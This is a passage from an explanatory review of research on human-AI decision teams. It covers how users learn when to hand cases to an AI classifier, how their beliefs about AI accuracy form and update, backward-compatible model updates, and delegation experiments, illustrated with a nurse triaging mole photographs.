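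These participants had only two categories, marked by colour, and got immediate feedback on every choice. The telephone nurse has to work out the categories herself and may not learn for months whether a patient could safely have waited. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, though, the designer already knows her categories and how well the AI does in each, so he could tell her which ones to hand over.

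## Users who learn from examples, and how to teach them

Users can tell at once which category a case belongs to if a colour or label marks it, but the kinds of photograph a classifier gets wrong often have no name. A nurse may remember only that the classifier once misjudged a mole with pen marks beside it, and hesitate when she sees something similar. In their 2021 paper on teaching people when to defer to a classifier, Mozannar and colleagues modelled users as relying on this kind of memory.

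### Deciding by resemblance

The model has two parts, a prior rule and a set of remembered examples. Under the prior rule, which the nurse uses before anyone teaches her about the classifier, she lets it decide if she thinks her own chance of error is at least ε. A natural value for ε is the classifier's overall error rate. Each remembered example z_i has a lesson r_i, which is 1 for "let the classifier decide" and 0 for "solve it yourself", and a cut-off γ_i. The lesson applies to a new case z only if the similarity K(z, z_i) is above γ_i, so a higher cut-off shrinks the region where the lesson applies.

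If any remembered examples apply, they replace the prior rule and vote on the case, each with a weight equal to its similarity:

r(z) = 1 if the applicable examples with r_i = 1 have a larger total similarity than those with r_i = 0

If no example applies, she falls back on the prior rule:

r(z) = 1 if her own chance of error on z ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 15% of photographs overall, so ε is 0.15, and the nurse remembers two examples from her training. The first was a mole with ink marks, with the lesson "solve it yourself" and a cut-off of 0.7. The second was a mole on the sole of a foot, with the lesson "let the classifier decide" and a cut-off of 0.6. Three new photographs arrive:

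| Photograph | Her chance of error | Similarity to ink example | Similarity to foot example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mole on the back | 5% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Nurse (prior rule) |
| Inked mole on the arm | 20% | 0.85 | 0.30 | Nurse (ink lesson) |
| Inked mole on the foot | 20% | 0.75 | 0.90 | Classifier (0.90 against 0.75) |

She would have given the second photograph to the classifier under the prior rule alone. Both lessons apply to the third, and the foot example outweighs the other because it looks more like the new case. That may be a mistake, since ink could also mislead the classifier on feet, and neither lesson covers what to do when they conflict.

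The prior rule can take into account an AI answer shown on the screen, but the remembered lessons depend only on how the case itself looks, so the model applies whether or not the user sees the AI's answer. The model also assumes that users always follow a remembered lesson within its region. In the model, a nurse who feels 99% sure of her own answer still hands the foot case to the AI, whereas a real nurse would probably weigh the lesson against what she can see.

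### Choosing the examples

A designer who accepts this model can choose the examples that would help the nurse most. He needs cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training, and an estimate of the nurse's chance of error on each. Software first labels each case with the better decision-maker, the nurse or the classifier, as in learning to defer. It then looks for the example and cut-off that would reduce the team's loss most if she remembered them, adds that example to the set, and repeats until the set is full.

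Suppose the nurse's prior rule leads to 100 wrong decisions on the designer's photographs. A lesson about ink would prevent 24 of them, a lesson about rulers left in the picture 22, and a lesson about feet 20. The software picks ink first. But 20 of those 22 ruler errors are on photographs that also contain ink, so the ruler lesson would now prevent only 2 more, and the software picks feet next.

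The designer can also require that at least a share α of the cases in each region have the same best decision-maker. With α = 1, a region has no exceptions. A lower value allows larger regions, in which the lesson is sometimes wrong.

For α = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove that this greedy search comes close to the best set of the same size:

loss after teaching ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss with the best set + (1/e) × loss without teaching

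Since 1/e is about 0.37, the search achieves at least 63% of the possible reduction. If the best set would cut the 100 wrong decisions to 40, the greedy set leaves at most 62. The proof relies on diminishing returns. When regions have no exceptions, a new lesson can only correct allocations, and it corrects fewer as earlier lessons cover more cases.

The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the nurse's prior rule and which photographs look alike to her, and that she draws the boundary of each region where he intended. It also applies only to the loss on the photographs from which the software picked the examples. Finding the smallest set of examples that reaches a target on separate photographs is NP-hard.

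Simulations show which of these assumptions matter most. In one, the users were better than the AI on average but handed over too much. With their prior rule alone, they were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than someone who always picked the better decision-maker. The table gives the gap after 30 examples, with no consistency requirement:

| What the designer got wrong | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
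| Nothing | 6.4 points |
| He did not know the prior rule | 6.9 points |
| Users misjudged the size of the regions | 9.7 points |
| He did not know where users make errors | 13.5 points |

So the designer can manage without knowing the nurse's habits, but he needs at least a rough idea of where she makes mistakes. In a related test, misjudging users' error rate on each topic by up to 25 percentage points made no noticeable difference.

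In another simulation, with small pictures in ten classes, a user who was perfect on six classes and guessed on the rest improved from 91.0% to 96.3% after four examples. The best learning-to-defer software reached 97.1%. In principle, a few examples can recover most of what software gains by allocating the cases, if the user learns perfectly from them.

### What people learned from the examples

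Real users have to work out the region for themselves, so the method teaches each example in four stages. The nurse first decides the case as she would at work. She then learns the correct answer, the classifier's answer and who should have decided. Next, she sees two cases near the edge of the region, one just inside it and one outside it, where the other decision-maker is the better choice. For the ink lesson, these might be a mole with a faint pen dot and one with a dark freckle beside it. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words.

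Mozannar and colleagues tried this with 150 online workers, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as films or musicians, and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 went through nine selected examples, each from a different topic. In the test, they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Their written lessons stayed on the screen.

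A second group of 50 learned from examples selected by LIME, a program that highlights the words that most influence an AI's answer. These workers also wrote lessons but saw no contrasting cases and no description of the regions. The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before choosing.

Everyone answered 15 test questions, and the AI was right on 7 of them. The scores below measure how far the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100:

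| | Taught by the method | Taught with LIME | Untaught, saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share handed to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

People taught with the method did as well overall as people who could see the AI's answers. They were better at recognising questions they should keep, but worse at choosing which ones to hand over. They scored 51 on the questions they handed over, and picking questions at random would have scored about 47. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the untaught group, who saw the AI's answers, did better on these questions because they pressed the button when the AI's answer matched their own, which was easier than selecting the text. Every group either was taught or saw the AI's answers, so the experiment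 doesn't measure how much teaching helps people who can't see the answers, compared with no preparation.

The researchers also read every lesson without looking at its writer's score. They counted a lesson as correct if it named the topic on which the AI was good or bad. Of the 50 people taught by the method, 25 wrote correct lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. Another 14 people taught by the method wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

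People who wrote correct lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. Some of this difference may come from ability, because a careful reader is likely to write better lessons and give better answers. Even people with correct lessons scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over. If they had followed their own rules, nearly every answer they accepted on the nine taught topics would have been right, but about half were wrong, even though the rules were still on the screen. Teaching people where the AI fails is therefore a different task from getting them to act on that knowledge, and the user model covers only the teaching.

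### Writing the lesson for the user

Since many people couldn't find the right lesson, a designer could write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated this. The researchers recorded how 25 people judged blurred road photographs with and without an AI that detects traffic lights. From such records, software can find groups of photographs where the way people already use the AI lowers their accuracy. It represents each photograph as a point on a kind of map, where pictures with similar content lie close together, and looks for circles on that map. A circle must be neither too small nor too large, have the same best decision-maker for most of its photographs, and offer a minimum expected gain. The map also includes the AI's output, so a rule can depend on what the AI answered.

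A language model then describes each region in words. It receives captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a first description. The software searches for two counterexamples: the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model uses these to rewrite the description, and the process repeats.

In the paper's example, the region contains empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. The search then found a busy city street at night, and after another round the description specified an uncongested highway.

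During onboarding, as the researchers call the training, people judge an example from each region, learn who was right, and then see the rule, a gallery of similar cases and the accuracy of people and AI in that region. They repeat the examples they got wrong. The researchers also tried showing the rule's recommendation beside each case at work. In both of their experiments, people saw the AI's answer before choosing. One experiment used the road photographs, and the other used exam questions on which GPT-3.5 gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation:

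| | Road photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road photographs, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also cut the time per photograph from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. One would hope for this result, because people and the AI were about equally accurate on these photographs and each could be right where the other was wrong.

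The evidence that the rules themselves caused the improvement is weaker. Another group practised on examples from a rival method, with feedback but no rules, and reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no onboarding, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit came from more than practice. But they don't report a test comparing the two kinds of onboarding directly, and a gap of 2.2 points between groups of 50 could easily be chance.

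On the exam questions, onboarding made no difference. The AI was 20 points better than people, so there were fewer cases where people should have overruled it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer the question, which gave people a warning even without onboarding. Recommendations alone seemed to lower accuracy, though not significantly after the correction.

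In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) put a warning next to the case instead of training users. The warning is a behaviour description, which they define as a statement of how an AI performs on a group of cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recommend descriptions that are simple, that tell the user what to do, and that cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore frequent alerts.

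They tested this with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI, some with AI, and some with AI and descriptions. Those with AI saw its answers, which the researchers had scripted, before making their own choices. Each person judged 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI was right on 19 of them. The other 10 came from two groups of cases, and the AI was right on only 40% of one group and 20% of the other. People who were given descriptions saw them with these 10 cases.

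On the reviews and the birds, people given the AI with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate overall than people given the AI without descriptions. The second comparison is the one that matters to a designer who has already installed an AI. On the satellite images, the three groups did not differ. People could classify about 90% of those images correctly unaided, while the scripted AI was right on 73%.

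The description helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the description eliminated that gap. People could tell the birds apart themselves, so they only needed a reason to look rather than rely on the AI's answer.

However, the description did not make people more accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, even though the AI was wrong on four out of five of them. A review can only be genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think people learned that the AI was probably wrong but still didn't know whether to overrule it. A better message might have been "the opposite answer is usually right".

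They also conclude that descriptions made people rely more on the AI in cases without a warning, which would make sense because a user who trusts the warnings can take the absence of one as a good sign. But they report no significant difference in those cases between people with and without descriptions, and descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

### What people believe without lessons

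Most users get no lessons and form their beliefs from whatever they happen to see. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, describe those beliefs with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how able a pupil is from how hard the questions are. Here, the ability and the difficulty are the ones a user attributes to the AI. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance that she gives the AI of being right is:

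believed chance = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ = believed ability − believed difficulty

If the nurse thinks the difficulty of a kind of photograph equals the classifier's ability, she expects the classifier to be right half the time. Her threshold of 87.5% corresponds to θ = 1.95, so she should hand over a kind of photograph if she thinks the classifier's ability exceeds the photographs' difficulty by at least 1.95. Kelly and colleagues measured users' beliefs and did not measure hand-overs, but their model can supply the estimate m in the rule for unseen hand-overs.

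The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose human and AI partners with similar true scores on each topic. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after every set.

Without feedback, people expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right than they did, and an AI to get 3.0 more. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that. By the end, they still rated a good AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally good person.

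People noticed that an AI was better at some topics than at others. A model of their beliefs that gave the AI a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates of its performance better than a model with a single general ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, and after 16 rounds of feedback their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

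This habit can hurt the nurse's results. The classifier that is right on 95% of flat moles and 60% of raised ones averages 77.5%. If she moves each figure halfway towards that average, she believes it is right on 86% of flat moles and 69% of raised ones. Both are below her threshold, so she solves everything herself and loses 0.30 on every flat mole, even though she has correctly noticed which kind the classifier is better at.

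Kelly and colleagues also asked whether people judge a partner by comparison with themselves. For a human partner, the best model assumed that people judged the partner's ability relative to their own and expected the partner to find the same questions hard. For an AI, a model with entirely separate abilities and question difficulties for the person and the AI did slightly better. This seems to conflict with the theory of human projection, in which people expect an AI to struggle where humans do. But the margin was small, and participants estimated scores on whole sets of mixed questions, which is a poor test of what they expect on a single question.

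### How fast beliefs change

People now use the same AI for many tasks, so their beliefs about how well it does one task may affect their beliefs about how well it does another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task in varying order. A scripted AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In every round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

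The researchers compared these beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a probability. After the t-th answer, the belief should move by:

step = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number n measures how firmly the user holds her starting belief, as if she had already seen n answers. To estimate n, the researchers asked people at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

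People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. Suppose a nurse starts out believing that the classifier is right on 95% of photographs, with n = 10. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to 86%, and she should stop handing photographs over. If she adjusts only half as far, her estimate falls to 91%, and she stops only after a second wrong answer. If her starting belief is firmer, with n = 100, she should stop after 9 wrong answers in a row, but adjusting half as far each time, she takes 19.

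Because n came from people's own predictions, the result means they changed their minds less than they said they would. This could be stubbornness, or they may have overestimated how much a single imagined answer would sway them.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If one person's belief was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. So if two people are 40 points apart after the grammar and picture tasks, they will start the trip-planning task 12 to 16 points apart, before they have any evidence about how the AI plans trips.

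Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. If AI systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others, success on one task is some evidence about the next, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately. The carry-over is an error only to the extent that people overestimate how strongly the skills are correlated, as Kelly and colleagues found they do with trivia.

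What people believed about the AI strongly predicted whether they handed it a case. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of self-confidence. According to the abstract, more confident people relied less on the AI even when their beliefs about it were the same, but the introduction reports that self-confidence did not predict their choices once beliefs were taken into account. This inconsistency matters when choosing between user models because Mahmood and colleagues' threshold model depends entirely on self-confidence.

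### When an update makes old lessons false

What a user has learned about an AI can become wrong when the developer replaces it with a new version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but she isn't told that its errors are now on elderly patients.

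The same thing could happen to the nurse. Suppose that in every 1,000 photographs, the old classifier is wrong on the 50 that contain ink and right on the others. She has learned this, so she solves the inked ones herself for 0.50 each and accepts the classifier's answers on the rest for 1 each, averaging 0.975. The new version is right on the inked photographs but wrong on 20 others. She doesn't know about the change, so she still solves the inked ones and now accepts 20 wrong answers at −3 each. Her average falls to 0.895, even though the classifier's accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%.

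Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues adapt the idea in two ways. An update is locally compatible with a user if the new version is right on every case where she trusts the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right on every case the old one got right, which protects all users whatever they have learned. Since few updates achieve this, the researchers also define a score:

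compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update adds no errors. The nurse's update scores 930/950, or 0.98, but she still loses more from the new errors than she gains from the improvement. The score weights every new error equally, whereas her loss depends on how many of them fall on photographs she accepts.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers used the assembly-line game with the Marvin AI. Workers had 75 rounds to learn where an 80% accurate Marvin failed, then played 75 more after an update made it 85% accurate. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, and the update raised the team's score. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors in new places. These workers earned less than those whose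 Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn where it failed.

Ordinary retraining gives a developer no protection against this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 cases, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the versions. They measured quality by the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Data | Linear: quality | Linear: compatibility | Network: quality | Network: compatibility |
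|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved quality, but the updated linear classifier for hospital deaths was wrong on 60% of the cases it had previously classified correctly. If the errors of two versions are unrelated, the score equals the new version's accuracy, so a score around 0.7 doesn't mean that retraining preserved anything. The jump from 200 to 5,000 cases is larger than most real updates, which may make these scores unusually low.

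The proposed remedy is an extra penalty in training. Let L be the usual log-loss of the new version on a case, and let μ be the weight the developer puts on compatibility:

new loss = L + μ × 1(old version was right) × L

In effect, cases that the old version got right count 1 + μ times and all others count once. With μ = 1, the penalty for a new error is twice the penalty for an old error that the classifier fails to fix.

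When the researchers raised μ for the linear classifiers, compatibility at first improved with little loss of quality. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, each further gain in compatibility reduced quality more. A developer can therefore usually make an update more compatible with little loss of quality, but not fully compatible. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old version had learned from few cases and its probabilities were poor.

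The penalty protects every earlier success, including those on cases the user never hands over. If the clinic knew which photographs the nurse accepts the classifier's answers on, it could apply the extra weight only to those and leave the classifier free to change on the rest. This would aim for local compatibility and should reduce accuracy less, but the clinic would need a good model of each nurse.

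The clinic could teach the nurse again instead of restricting the update. Bansal and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, but they doubt that experts will take a new course after every release, and an updated classifier may differ from the old one in too many ways to summarise. The problem is worse when beliefs update at half speed, because a nurse who has watched the old version succeed a thousand times will need to see many failures before she stops trusting the new one.

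## What people do when the choice is theirs

People who know where a classifier fails don't always hand over the right cases. In the experiment with Wikipedia questions, people who had written correct lessons still passed the AI many questions it got wrong. Under the expected-utility rule, a person should hand a case over whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). Researchers have paid people to make this choice in several experiments, and in one they also calculated how software would have allocated the same cases.

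### People who hand over images, and software that does

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) gave 449 online workers 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. The workers chose one of ten labels for each photograph, with example pictures for each label. A third of the workers could instead press a button that passed the photograph to an image classifier. The researchers told these workers how accurate the classifier was (it was right on 77 of the 100), but never showed them its answers. Each right answer earned the worker five cents, whether it came from the worker or the classifier.

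For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen if the software assigned each photograph to the AI or to a person. Their rule gave the AI any photograph on which its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and sent the rest to people. Nobody received photographs this way, so they took the answers of 146 workers who had labelled all 100 photographs and counted only those on the photographs that the rule would have sent to people.

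| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may hand images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which passes images to people when unsure | 87.0% |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The software's rule did far better, and only 3 of the 146 worker-AI pairs scored below the AI alone. If every photograph had gone to whichever of the worker and the AI would get it right, accuracy would have been 89.9%, so the software achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over the AI alone.

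A wrong answer earned nothing but carried no penalty, so β was 0. A worker should have handed over every photograph on which her own chance of being right was below 77%, and a few above that to save effort. If she was right 72% of the time and could not tell which photographs she would get wrong, the best plan was to hand over all 100. That would have earned her more than the average worker with the button earned using their own judgment, and saved most of the hour the task took.

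Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested machine-initiated deferral with people who actually received the cases. For each distorted picture, their software used earlier human answers to estimate whether a person or the AI was more likely to label it correctly. Each of the 196 participants labelled 20 pictures for a flat fee. One group knew that the AI had passed them the pictures, a second received pictures selected the same way but did not know it, and a third labelled pictures chosen at random.

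The first two groups were right on 84.5% and 83.7% of their pictures, and the third on 67.1%. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the pictures it handed to people. Person and AI together were right on 80.0% of all the pictures, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone, which implies that people received about 17% of them. Knowing about the AI made no detectable difference, unlike in the camera-trap experiment.

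People who received selected pictures were also more satisfied with the task and more confident in their ability. Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence explains part of the rise in accuracy. However, they measured confidence after the task, and the software had selected pictures that people find easy, so people may have felt capable because they had just done well. The experiment had no group that could pass pictures to the AI, so the direct comparison between the two directions comes from Fügener and colleagues.

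### Whether people know what they know

Fügener and colleagues blame the poor hand-overs on a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to tell what one knows from what one doesn't. Their main evidence comes from the photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label. Among these, difficulty had no visible effect on the choice, and about 18% of workers handed over a photograph whether 20% or 60% of people could label it. Among the rest, the share fell from about 18% to 2% as the photographs got easier, as one would expect from people who know their own strengths.

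In a second experiment, 453 workers also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely, and another received advice to hand over everything below 4. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically:

| Group | Share handed over | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

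The workers followed the advice, since they handed over more than twice as many photographs. But the gain from explaining the rule could be due to chance, and the gain from enforcing it was barely statistically significant. Neither group did detectably better than the AI alone. The researchers conclude that people applied a sensible rule to a poor estimate of their own ability. On the harder photographs, people's average certainty was unrelated to how many of them labeled the photograph correctly.

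People's certainty ratings did track their accuracy. In the group with free choice, people were right on 43% of the photographs they kept at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. The AI was right on 77% overall, so a threshold between 3 and 4 seems well placed. Given this pattern, it is surprising that enforcing the rule gained so little.

One possible reason is that some photographs are hard for both people and the AI. If workers under the enforced rule were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the overall accuracy of 77.5% implies that the AI was right on only about 59% of those it received, far below its average. The true figure may be higher, because workers under this rule may have rated themselves 4 too readily. But if the AI does worse than usual on the photographs that people find hard, a person who knows her own weaknesses perfectly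 can still hand over too many unless she also knows how the AI does on those photographs.

The nurse faces this problem with blurred photographs. If she is right on 75% of them and relies on the classifier's overall accuracy of 90%, she will hand them all over. If blur also reduces the classifier's accuracy to 65%, expected accuracy on each photograph falls from 75% to 65%, even though she judged her own limits correctly. With her usual payoffs, she averages −0.10 when she classifies a blurred photograph herself and −0.40 when she hands it over.

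### Misjudging the AI

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether information about the AI and the cases helps people decide which cases to hand over. They asked 240 people in the United States whether various individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, given each one's age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first decided for each of 12 cases whether to let an AI answer, without seeing its answer, and then classified all 12 themselves. Participants earned five pence for each correct final answer.

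Some people could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of high earners in an occupation. Others could look up the AI's accuracy for each attribute. A third group had both kinds of information and a fourth had neither. Compared with this last group, the final answers improved by:

| Information | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| About incomes only | 1.7 points |
| About the AI only | 2.5 points |
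| Both | 7.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant, and the group with both kinds of information also did significantly better than either group with one. This fits the expected-utility rule, which compares the AI's probability of being right with the person's own. Learning that the AI is right on 80% of salespeople is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how well she would do on them herself.

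Spitzer and colleagues attribute the third group's gain to better choices about which cases to hand over, because the group passed the AI only about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than people with no information, a difference that could be chance. Facts about incomes could also have improved people's own answers, which count towards the same total. But if that were the main reason, the group with only those facts should have gained more than the 1.7 points it did.

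People can also overreact to good information about an AI, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, as Fügener and colleagues describe them, people who watched an algorithm make mistakes lost much more confidence in it than in a human who made mistakes at the same task. But Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people who had to choose between advice from an algorithm and from another person preferred the algorithm's, so the aversion isn't a general dislike of machines.

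An overreaction like this has the same effect on the nurse as any other false belief, because one bad miss could make her refuse answers that are still worth accepting.

Feedback on every case might therefore help or harm. In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues repeated their experiment with 289 new workers. After each photograph, whether they had classified it themselves or handed it over, half of the workers saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. The workers with feedback handed over 12.4% of photographs and the others 12.0%. Accuracy was also almost the same, at 54.4% and 53.4%. Either the feedback had no effect, or workers learned that the AI was usually right but trusted it less after seeing its errors, and the two effects cancelled out.

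Accuracy in both groups was about twenty points lower than in the earlier experiments. Fügener and colleagues point to a general fall in the quality of work on this website during the pandemic. But the AI was right on 77% of the photographs, so a typical worker could have gained more than twenty points by handing over everything. The median worker in each group handed over about one photograph in a hundred, even though workers had reason to hand over more whether they wanted to finish quickly or earn more. Poor knowledge of which photographs are difficult doesn't explain this, because workers could see without it, from a hundred rounds of feedback, that the AI was better overall.

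### Valuing the decision itself

People may keep a case because they want to decide it, even when they believe the AI is more likely to be right. Owens and colleagues use the term "control premium" for the earnings a person gives up to make a choice herself. Seen only through people's choices, this desire for control looks the same as overconfidence. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask people how likely they and the AI each are to be right, and then check whether their choices follow from their answers.

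Fügener and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their ratings can't settle the question. They argue that workers were not reluctant to use the AI, since workers handed over more cases when they were less certain and followed the rule once they had learned it. But a worker who values control would also hand over the cases she is least sure of first, only fewer of them, and she might follow the rule out of politeness or because she thinks that is the task. Certainty ratings were also higher when a low rating would have triggered an automatic hand-over, and the researchers suggest that some workers may have overstated their certainty so they could classify the photograph themselves.

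Adding this preference to the nurse's threshold takes one extra term. Let k be the value she places on deciding a case herself, in the same units as λ. If she solves the case, she now gains:

solve: (1 + β)a − β − λ + k

The payoff from accepting stays the same, so she accepts if:

p ≥ a − (λ − k)/(1 + β)

With k = 0.1, the value she places on deciding exactly offsets the effort, and her threshold rises from 0.875 to 0.90. With k = 0.2, it rises to 0.925, which is above her own accuracy. She then solves photographs herself even when the classifier would be right on 91% of them. The clinic earns 0.50 on each of these, instead of the 0.64 it would earn if she handed them over. She counts her own payoff as 0.70 because she adds the 0.20 she gets from deciding.

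Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether k belongs in the calculation. If she takes pride in her work and would quit a job that consisted of pressing "accept", the clinic has a reason to count k. But if a patient asks why she overruled a better classifier, her enjoyment of diagnosing moles is a poor answer. Because k determines which of the classifier's answers she will accept, a designer needs to know its size even without settling this question.

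Blame affects the threshold differently, because it depends on the outcome. Suppose that the clinic blames the nurse more for a wrong answer she accepted than for one of her own, and that this costs her an extra b. She should then accept if:

p ≥ [(1 + β)a − λ + b] / (1 + β + b)

If b is 1, the threshold is again 0.90, and if b is 3, it is about 0.93. No error penalty in the basic rule could raise the threshold above her own accuracy, but blame can, because it applies to only one of her two options. If she can excuse an error by pointing to the machine, b is negative. At b = −1, her threshold drops to 0.83, so she accepts answers that she would refuse if she had to take full responsibility for them.

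People may weigh delegation differently when the other party is a human colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on field experiments with human and AI teammates, notes that delegating to a person involves negotiation and trust as well as dividing tasks. A nurse who hesitates to interrupt a busy colleague may not hesitate to use software. If so, she would hand more cases to a classifier than to an equally accurate colleague.

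### How much accuracy people trade away

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested whether people consider someone else's enjoyment when assigning work. They asked 200 people to play a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, the managers saw how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with her other work. A model in which managers weigh both factors fitted their choices better than models with only one.

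On average, 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. The managers gave more weight to sparing the worker a task she would dislike than to giving her one she would enjoy. It took 3.0 points of dislike, but 4.1 points of enjoyment, to offset a point of accuracy.

In a second experiment with 600 people, each project also had low, medium or high stakes. A point of accuracy was worth 3.0, 4.0 and 6.1 points of enjoyment, respectively. So if a worker would enjoy a project 30 points more than her usual work, managers would give up about ten points of accuracy for her at low stakes and about five at high stakes. The extended threshold also moves less when stakes are higher. It moves by k/(1 + β), so if the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision doubles, a fixed k makes up for half as much accuracy.

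The participants were choosing for an imaginary worker. A nurse deciding about her own cases might value her enjoyment more than a manager would, or might be embarrassed to give up accuracy for it. The experiment does show that people think it legitimate to let something other than accuracy affect how cases are allocated, and that they do so consistently.

The same experiments tested 21 large language models as managers, since companies may let such models assign work. Most also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but their policies differed widely, even among models from the same developer. Nearly all were more sensitive to the stakes than people. Compared with people, 17 gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes and 19 gave accuracy more weight at high stakes. A clinic that lets a language model allocate cases therefore shouldn't assume that the model sends each case to whoever is more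 likely to be right.

### What people say they would hand over

In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) studied what people would like to delegate to AI. They distinguished four arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything. They expected people to delegate more when a task is difficult or when they trust the AI, and less when they care about doing the task themselves. In the nurse's rule, difficulty lowers a and raises λ, trust raises p, and caring about the task raises k.

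Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States about 45 tasks for AI agents, which can carry out several steps on a user's behalf. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it:

| Answer | Share of answers |
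|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

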